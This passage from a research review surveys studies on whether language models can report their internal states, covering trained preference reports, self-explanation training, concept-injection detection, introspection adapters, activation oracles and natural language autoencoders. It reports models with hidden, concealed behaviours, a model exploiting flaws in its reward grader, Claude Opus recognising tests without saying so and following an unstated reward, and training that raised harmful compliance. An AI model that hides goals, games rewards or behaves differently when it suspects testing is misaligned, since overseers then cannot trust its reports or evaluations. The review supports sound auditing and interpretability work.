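The models trained on 50 choices for each decision-maker. The researchers then had them make new choices and worked out from these the weights the models were using. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at any earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

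The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the same question, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The reports therefore reflected something the models had acquired in training that an outsider could not have guessed from the question.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest measured in people, about 0.8. The researchers based the correct reports on the weights they had chosen, not on measurements of the models' activations.

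The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. When choosing for 100 new decision-makers, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of, for example, what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This carry-over is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about random preferences. Most people's tastes in cereal are easy to guess, so the training may have taught the models to turn ordinary assumptions into numbers more accurately. A comparison with another model's guesses would help rule this out. The new cases also had the same form as the old ones, with two options and five attributes, and the study didn't test reports about any other kind of process.

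The study also doesn't establish that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models on choices may have taught them, as a side effect, to describe the preferences, which is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett later warned about. Singh and colleagues accept that the design rules out inference from the input, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. A stored preference is in the weights and affects every choice of its kind, while a model's doubt about one digit in a multiplication, if it has any, exists only in the activations of that run.

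### When reports become accurate

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for causal bypassing inside the network. They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and trained adapters on choices but never on reports. All five models learned to choose well, but only the largest came to report its new preferences with any accuracy, and only late in training.

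After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a tuned 32-billion-parameter model correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

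These figures come from models that had to report immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training. They tested this on only one training run and do not establish how the reasoning helped. The model might have worked through imaginary choices and drawn conclusions from them. Either way, early in training the model could reach the information by reasoning in writing, even though it could not yet report it accurately without doing so.

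To find out what had changed between the two versions, the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers and recorded where the choices and reports began to get worse. In the later version, this happened five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network. The researchers suggest that training had moved the preferences to layers where the network's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them. This fits a general limit on a model's access to its own processing, since a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

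The researchers tested the idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and could not report accurately after ordinary training. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were at or below chance. The improvement therefore depended on which layers were trained, not only on how many. In Google's Gemma 4, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two models and were associated with preferences stored in earlier layers, but the reports did not lag behind the choices as they had in Qwen.

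### A test for a shared cause

A grounded report would depend on the same internal preference that drives the choice. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this without using the content of the report. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small adapter on the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and another on the late version, using the same examples of the character's choices. In all 64 resulting models, choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.9 or higher. Reports correlated with choices at more than 0.9 in the models built on the late version, but at less than 0.3 in those built on the early version.

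For each model, they turned the extra adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its outputs contributed to the change in the model's predictions. They did this once while the model made choices and once while it reported weights, which gave two long lists of scores, a and b. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts of the adapter in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In both groups, reports relied most on the adapter at layer 38. The accurate reporters' choices also relied most on layer 38, but the inaccurate reporters' choices relied most on layer 49, which comes too late for its output to reach layer 38.

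These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that scored highest on one task, then tested the model on the other. In the models that reported accurately, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is direct evidence, which earlier studies of trained preferences lacked, that choices and reports shared a cause.

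The test separates groups of models better than it classifies individual models. The accurate reporters' scores varied widely and overlapped with those of the inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose true reports don't depend on the preference they describe. All the accurate reporters were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some other difference between the versions could have contributed to the gap in scores. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the early version alone, similarity still correlated with accuracy, but only at 0.2.

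The setting is also narrow, with simple preferences over five attributes stored in small adapters on one family of models. And the model's choices and reports could share a cause without any monitoring. Training may have stored something like "Gregor Samsa wants a quiet washing machine", which the model uses both to choose for him and to answer questions about how he weights each attribute. The report would then be accurate and grounded, but it would describe a character's tastes rather than how the model reached its decision.

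## Can training teach a model to report its internal states?

Ordinary training does not involve comparing what a model writes about its activations with the activations themselves. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting text that people wrote, and post-training rewards the replies that people or grading programs prefer. A model that wrote "I was not sure" because it had detected a near-tie between options would receive no more reward than one that wrote it because it had learned when people tend to.

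Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed rewarding a model for accurate answers to questions about itself. Researchers would train it on many kinds of questions whose answers they could check, such as whether it could perform a given task, which words in the prompt most influenced its answer, or whether it had computed a particular feature. If the questions were varied enough, the model might learn to consult its internal states, and the skill might carry over to questions that nobody can check. Perez and Long wanted to know whether AI systems have pain, desires or other morally significant states, but a developer might also want to know why a model preferred one method of proof to another.

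They suggested holding out whole categories of questions from training, to see whether training on one kind of self-knowledge improved another. They also suggested training a control model on matched questions that require no self-knowledge. For example, the main model would learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", while the control would learn to answer "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the two models then answered a new question differently, self-examination might explain the difference.

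### Features, swapped activations and hints

The proposal depends on having correct answers about a network's internal processes, and researchers could supply few in 2023. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained such answers from interpretability tools and trained models on three tasks.

The first task was to describe features, which are directions in the residual stream that respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as city names. A public catalogue already had automatically written descriptions of many features in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers inserted a feature's vector in place of an input token's vector and trained the model to write the matching description. They tested it on 1,550 features left out of training.

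For the second task, they gave a model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They trained the model to predict whether its answer would change, and to what. The third task used multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model had to predict how removing the hint would affect its answer.

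| Task | Model explained | Trained on itself | Another model trained to explain it | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Swapped activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

The scores for features are average grades out of 100 from another model, and the other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer changed in about half. Models also learned to explain themselves from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final grade on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final grade.

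Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. Singh and colleagues reply that a model's advantage in explaining itself follows from the architecture. A model already works in its own representational format, while a different model must first learn to translate it, so the advantage doesn't imply a separate process of self-examination.

Several of Li and colleagues' results support this reply. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a grade of 77.0. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 when describing whole activations from the smaller model. Its score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first fitted a conversion between the two models' activations, still below the smaller model's 49.7 on its own activations. The post-trained version of Gemma 2 9B described the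 original model's features better than the original did, by 57.1 to 43.5. Similarity to the target and general skill at answering questions both seem to matter, and a different model can have both.

A shared format explains the hint results less directly, because the model received only text in that task. Qwen could have simulated the answer it would give without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suggest models do when they predict their own behavior. That would explain the 25-point gap without any second-order computation.

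The set-up also differs from self-monitoring. The researchers kept an unchanged copy of each model as the target, so the trained model described the model as it was before training. In the first two tasks, they also gave it the relevant vector as an input, so it learned to put a vector into words but didn't have to find that vector among its own activations while doing something else.

### Which expert handled the word "cat"?

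Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states they had just been in. In many current models, each layer has a set of smaller networks, called experts, in place of the MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping asked the models, for example, which expert in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. The answer is a number that anyone with access to the activations can check. He calls the ability proprioception, after the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking.

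Two other groups of questions were about the model's predictions. One covered the final layer, for example how high the entropy of the prediction had been at a given word. The other covered what the logit lens would show at an intermediate layer.

Training on such questions changes the model's weights and therefore the correct answers. Suppose layer 17 sends "cat" to expert 12 at first, but to expert 30 after some training. If the researcher had stored the original answer, the model could reproduce it only by learning to associate "12" with the text, which would teach it to ignore its actual state. Geiping therefore took each answer from the same pass through the network that he used to compute the training error. He also gave a tenth of the usual weight to examples that a lookup table could answer from the word alone.

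The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in each of the layers that use them. Geiping trained separate versions on the routing, final-prediction and logit-lens questions, and tested them in free conversation on prompts they hadn't trained on:

| What the model had to report | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| The expert at another rank, such as third | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
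| The likeliest next token other than the actual one | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| The entropy of the prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| The next token's probability at an intermediate layer | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| The layer at which the top prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A version trained only to name the top expert was right 70.5% of the time, and 62.5% of the time on cases the lookup table got wrong. The 78.1% in the fifth row is much less impressive, since the lookup table did almost as well. Geiping also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. He found that the model could report its routing somewhat accurately.

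The skill worked in situations the training hadn't covered. The model could answer after more conversational turns than it had trained with, and it could report which experts had handled a word in its own previous report.

These results show that the model learned more than a fixed answer for each word. They don't fully show that it read its internal state, because the choice of expert also depends on context, which the lookup table ignores. A better control would be to train a different model on the same questions and answers, as Binder and colleagues did with self-prediction.

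Geiping's third criterion for proprioception is that a natural change in the model's internal state should change its report even when the text stays the same. He tested this with near-ties between experts. Tiny rounding differences can send the same word to one expert when the software processes a prompt alone, and to another when it processes several prompts together. The model failed this test because it could only guess which expert had run, although it usually named one of the two candidates. The test is extremely demanding, since the two states are almost identical.

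He also forced the router to choose a different expert. The version trained in conversation named the substitute more often than chance, except when the substitute was chosen completely at random. One explanation is that the change disrupted the parts of the network that produce the report. Another is that the model had learned to work out which experts its router would favour, without detecting which one had run. In normal operation, this would usually give the same answer as detecting the expert, but it would miss an unexpected choice.

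Geiping concludes that the training leaves capabilities intact if done correctly, though some scores fell. The version trained on four kinds of routing questions dropped from 87.8% to 77.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but its GSM8K score barely changed. One version of Qwen lost nearly 30 points on GSM8K, which Geiping attributes to poorly chosen training settings. Measures of honesty stayed much the same, and the models claimed human attributes, such as owning a toothbrush, less often.

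### Learning to detect injected concepts

Concept injection also supplies exact labels. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on injections of 500 concepts. In half the examples, the model had to report and name the injected concept. The rest included examples with no injection, with random noise, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

The models were then tested on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models falsely reported an injection in control trials. Results varied widely between models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

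The high scores depended on how the vectors were made. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made the training vectors in much the same way as Lindsey. They then tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors made by ten other methods, giving all the vectors the same length. Gemma detected 96% of the vectors from a method whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity 0.91), but only 1% from a method with a similarity of 0.29. Gemma had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions, and it missed other changes of the same size.

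Singh and colleagues see this danger in fine-tuning, which may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. The naming results look more general, because a mechanism that only detects injections could not name concepts that were absent from the training. Gemma also named the injected concept in 89% of trials when the prompt asked about a different one. But some of the correct naming could still be concept leakage, in which the injected vector directly causes the model to output the word.

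The effects of different concept vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through Gemma's layers. Their average similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. The researchers found no small group of attention heads that detected the injections. When they predicted a concept vector's effect at the last layer and added it there directly, Gemma was as likely to report an injection as after a normal one. The original Gemma transformed the vectors similarly, so training seems mainly to have linked an existing transformation to a report.

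Learning to report injections didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, all five trained models they tested gave that answer more often than their untrained versions, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because strong injections often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones fluently gave the wrong answer. The training also rewarded the models only for reporting an injection, not for using that signal to correct an answer.

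Training Gemma to detect injections reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the adapter to 90% strength preserved detection but raised GSM8K accuracy only to 33.2%. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, compared with 1% before training.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained smaller models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over the layers and strengths they tested, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Larger models gained less, rising from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion.

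Variety in training mattered a lot. The 1B model reached only 28.2% when the injections always came at the same layer, and 14.9% when the training used random noise instead of concept vectors. As with Gemma, learning to report one kind of disturbance did little to help the model report another.

Hahami and colleagues also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question they had not been trained on. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which the researchers take as evidence that it learned a general way to read disturbances. But guessing gives 50%, and the 3B and 8B models averaged less than that. The trained 1B model was always right at the best combination of layer and strength, so it learned something that transfers, but only under some conditions. The researchers leave open whether the skill extends to natural states, such as a conflict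 between two readings of an ambiguous prompt.

### One adapter for many models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe habits acquired in fine-tuning. They made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One variant played down fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors when asked to correct spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter across the variants, so that a variant with the adapter attached would describe its own habit when asked about unusual behaviour. A second stage of training used preference pairs to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

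The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and are trained not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, the agent's guesses included the right answer 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined activations. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

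The adapter also worked on models that differed more from the training variants. The researchers made nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. In seven of them, answers given with the adapter revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 ways of exploiting flaws in the program that scored its replies. It reported 16 of these with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the goal that connected them, which was to get a high score.

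Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often invents behaviours, which is a serious weakness. Even on a model with none of the trained habits, it tends to describe habits from its training set. An auditor therefore has to treat even a correct description as a lead and confirm it.

A learned association between questions and answers can't explain the correct reports. All the variants received the same adapter and the same general questions, so differences between their reports had to come from the variants themselves. But the adapter may have responded to traces of the fine-tuning subject rather than to the behaviour itself. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave such traces in a model's activations even when the model is discussing something else. An adapter that had learned to describe them could mention fire safety without detecting any tendency to mislead people about it. The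 researchers tried to limit these clues by mixing in ordinary conversations and removing explicit references to some of the behaviours. They do not claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

Most of the information the adapter uses seems to be present in the model already. In Qwen3-14B, adding one vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The vector was the same in every case, like Macar and colleagues' trained bias vector, so the answers had to come from the rest of the network. Larger models also benefited more from a full adapter. The rate of correct descriptions of new behaviours from the training categories was 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% in the one with 14 billion.

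These habits are stored in the weights, like the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o. A model that describes these habits well may therefore still be unable to report a passing state, such as doubt about one step in its reasoning.

### From checkable states to uncheckable ones

Perez and Long hoped that training on one kind of self-knowledge would transfer to quite different kinds, but the evidence so far is mostly negative. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers did no better on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report learned preferences, the models also got better at reporting preferences they already had, but the new questions had the same form as the training questions. The introspection adapter has generalised furthest, since it described habits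 that differed in both content and origin from those in its training, though every test still required a description of behaviour.

Geiping tested transfer most broadly. After the conversation stage of training, none of his LFM models predicted its own answers better than the original, which scored 41.3%. The version trained on final predictions reported 20.6% of concept injections, up from zero, but it reported an injection in 34.9% of trials that had none. The version trained on all twelve kinds of question reported 11.5% of injections, and gave false alarms in 8.0% of trials without one. Learning to name experts and estimate entropies evidently didn't give the models a general sense of their own states.

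These were small models, and Geiping's questions all concerned low-level quantities. A much larger model trained on routing, injected concepts, habits and preferences together might learn a common method more easily than a separate trick for each. Success on new categories would then be evidence for the hope, although it could not confirm a report about a state that nobody can measure. Geiping classes the proposal's training questions as proprioception, except for those about simple facts such as a model's name. He classes its final questions as introspection, which he considers a separate ability. If he is right, the skill would have to carry over from proprioception to introspection.

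Training may also change the state that researchers want the model to report. Perez and Long raised this concern, and Geiping observed a version of it when many of the correct answers shifted during training. This doesn't matter much for routing, because he could measure the new answers. If researchers couldn't check the state, they couldn't tell whether they had taught the model to describe it or had changed it to fit the description.

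Of these trained reports, reports of entropy, which is how uncertain the model was at a given word, come closest to a judgement about reasoning. Geiping's results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, suggest that learning to report entropy doesn't help a model know which of its answers to doubt. He measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The original model scored 78.2, and the version that had learned to report its entropy and other final predictions scored 74.7.

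## Can a separately trained reader put a model's activations into words?

Training a model to report its own states changes the model, and in some experiments it badly damaged other abilities. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and training a second network, the reader, to interpret its activations. The reader takes vectors from the first model's residual stream and describes them in ordinary English. It is often a copy of the first model, since a copy already represents information in the same way.

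### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

An early version of this method needed no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copied a vector from one run of a model into a second run, where the prompt encouraged the model to describe what the vector represented. For example, the prompt could be "Tell me facts about X", with the vector in place of X. In one test, they took vectors from successive layers while a model processed the end of the name "Alexander the Great". The first descriptions were of Great Britain, later ones were of the Great Depression, and the last were of Alexander.

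The second run doesn't receive the original text, so it can get the subject only from the vector. But its remaining layers can add knowledge that the vector doesn't contain, a problem that later readers share. For example, a vector that represents only Texas might lead the second run to mention Austin, even if the first run had not yet derived Austin.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. At an early layer, the researchers add the vector from the other model, v, to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

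h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

The training data contained about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting the text before or after an activation.

An oracle could answer many such questions by working out what was in the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also asked about facts the text didn't contain. Some of the models the oracle read had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined activations. Other models had learned facts about fictional people. When the text contained only a person's name, the oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before training.

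The oracles often guess because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely tell which of two answers a model was about to give, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5, and that it made up answers to arithmetic problems. An oracle can fail even when the activations contain the information it needs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from models with a secret word can teach it to leave out the concept those activations contain.

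### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed by Anthropic researchers that does not need such questions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is a passage of English.

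An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token vector in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. It needs only the layers up to the one where the activation came from, so the researchers remove the rest. If h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises

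L = average of |h − R(V(h))|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

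This objective doesn't require readable English, and unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned. To check whether the two parts were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

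### A planned rhyme and an ignored tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA explanation at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into vectors, then added the difference to Claude's residual stream at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

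The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

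A third case comes closer to self-checking. A user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a trace of the network's computation supported this account. At the token where Opus gave its answer, the explanations also referred to deception and to something being incorrect. Opus may therefore have registered the mismatch internally, although the trace did not test the references to deception and error.

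### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined and did not write that it suspected a test, but an NLA explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated that Opus thought it was being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Opus never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench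 Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so it sometimes picks up the subject of a conversation. But it responded as expected when the researchers changed the conditions. Steering Opus towards the idea of being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations.

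The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly Opus believed it was in a test. Using more than 50 tokens would tend to raise the rates. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared in Opus's written output, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. For example, an explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and test important findings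 by other methods.

A claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can compare with the transcript. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can draw its own conclusions from an activation and present them as the model's. It also reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it reports. In a test where an AI agent had to uncover a model's hidden motive, NLAs trained about two-thirds of the way up the network never mentioned the central idea, while those trained just below the midpoint did. With the lower layer, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA.

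### What good reconstruction establishes

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue, without running experiments, that the training objective can't establish whether an explanation is true. They imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second describes what the state does. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. A false description that produced nearly the same vector would therefore score about as well as a true one.

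Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that losing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than losing false ones, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's processing. They also object to the evidence on test awareness, because a state that represented how artificial a prompt looked would respond to steering and realistic rewriting in the same way as a belief about being tested.

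The original paper recommends treating explanations as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but consider it hard to follow in the most important cases, because nobody can observe whether a deployed model believes it is in a test or has a hidden goal. They propose a partial remedy based on the rhyme experiment. Researchers would edit the part of an explanation that describes a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts.

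Their argument shows that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence for such a description, but not how often the descriptions are wrong. Training somewhat discourages useless text, because explanations have a limited length. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that added the same irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every explanation in the initial training data. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. But a false claim that varied with the activation might survive, since it could help the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

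Denamganaï (2026) tested a related prediction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reconstructor converted competing explanations into vectors, and the explanation whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The original explanation beat explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original explanation was true. Where it already contained an invented detail, neither version was right, which would pull the result towards chance.

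Changes to the training may reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the reconstructor to model the range of activations that would fit an explanation instead of a single vector. This limited the growth of invented claims in three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims near the end of training, which made explanations more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer's explanations avoided errors only because they became vague. The grader could check only claims about the text and ignored claims about the model's inner state.

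Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's explanations could be used to identify the cause of a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option, then used the NLA explanation to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after 100 steps of training, and a better NLA design didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, a model that follows a hint without mentioning it may have no internal record of the hint's influence to report.

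### Being read and reading oneself

When Opus reported 491, only the researchers saw the explanations that referred to something incorrect. The NLA produced those explanations from the model's activations, but they had no effect on the model, so the rest of its reply would have been the same if nobody had run the NLA.

A separately trained reader's explanation of a model is not the model's own, even when the two are very similar. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle and the model it reads share all their weights except for two small adapters. But the oracle runs separately, on a different prompt, and the model has no access to its conclusions. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* calls a model introspective if its explanations of itself match its own mechanisms or behaviour and have a privileged, causal connection to them. An NLA's explanation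 could match the model's mechanisms perfectly and still not count as introspection, because the model didn't produce it.

Keeping the verbalizer separate from the model helps auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test, but Claude could then reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed the first time, or answer dishonestly. The verbalizer receives one activation from the original run, so it has less opportunity to reinterpret the conversation, and its training doesn't reward it for protecting Claude. Because of this separation, the model can't use an NLA's output unless someone gives it back.

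### Returning the description to the model

Suppose a model is writing out a long multiplication and its activations hold two candidates for a digit. Software could send the activation at that digit to a verbalizer and add its explanation to the model's context. The model could then redo the step.

The model would have to decide how far to trust the explanation, because if the verbalizer invented a doubt, the model might change a correct digit. Running the verbalizer on every token would also take a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so something would have to select which activations to explain.

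A fair test would need to separate the benefit of the internal information from the benefit of a second attempt. One group of models could receive the real explanation, a second an explanation from an unrelated problem, and a third only an instruction to check again. A fourth could receive comments from a model that had read only the transcript, and comparing it with the first group would show whether the activations added anything.

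No published experiment appears to have given a model a reader's description of its activations so that it could check its own reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing came closest, while testing whether models have knowledge they don't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen saw either the text or NLA explanations of its own activations at a few points in the text. Across 32 wordings of each question, it was almost always more accurate with the explanations than with the text.

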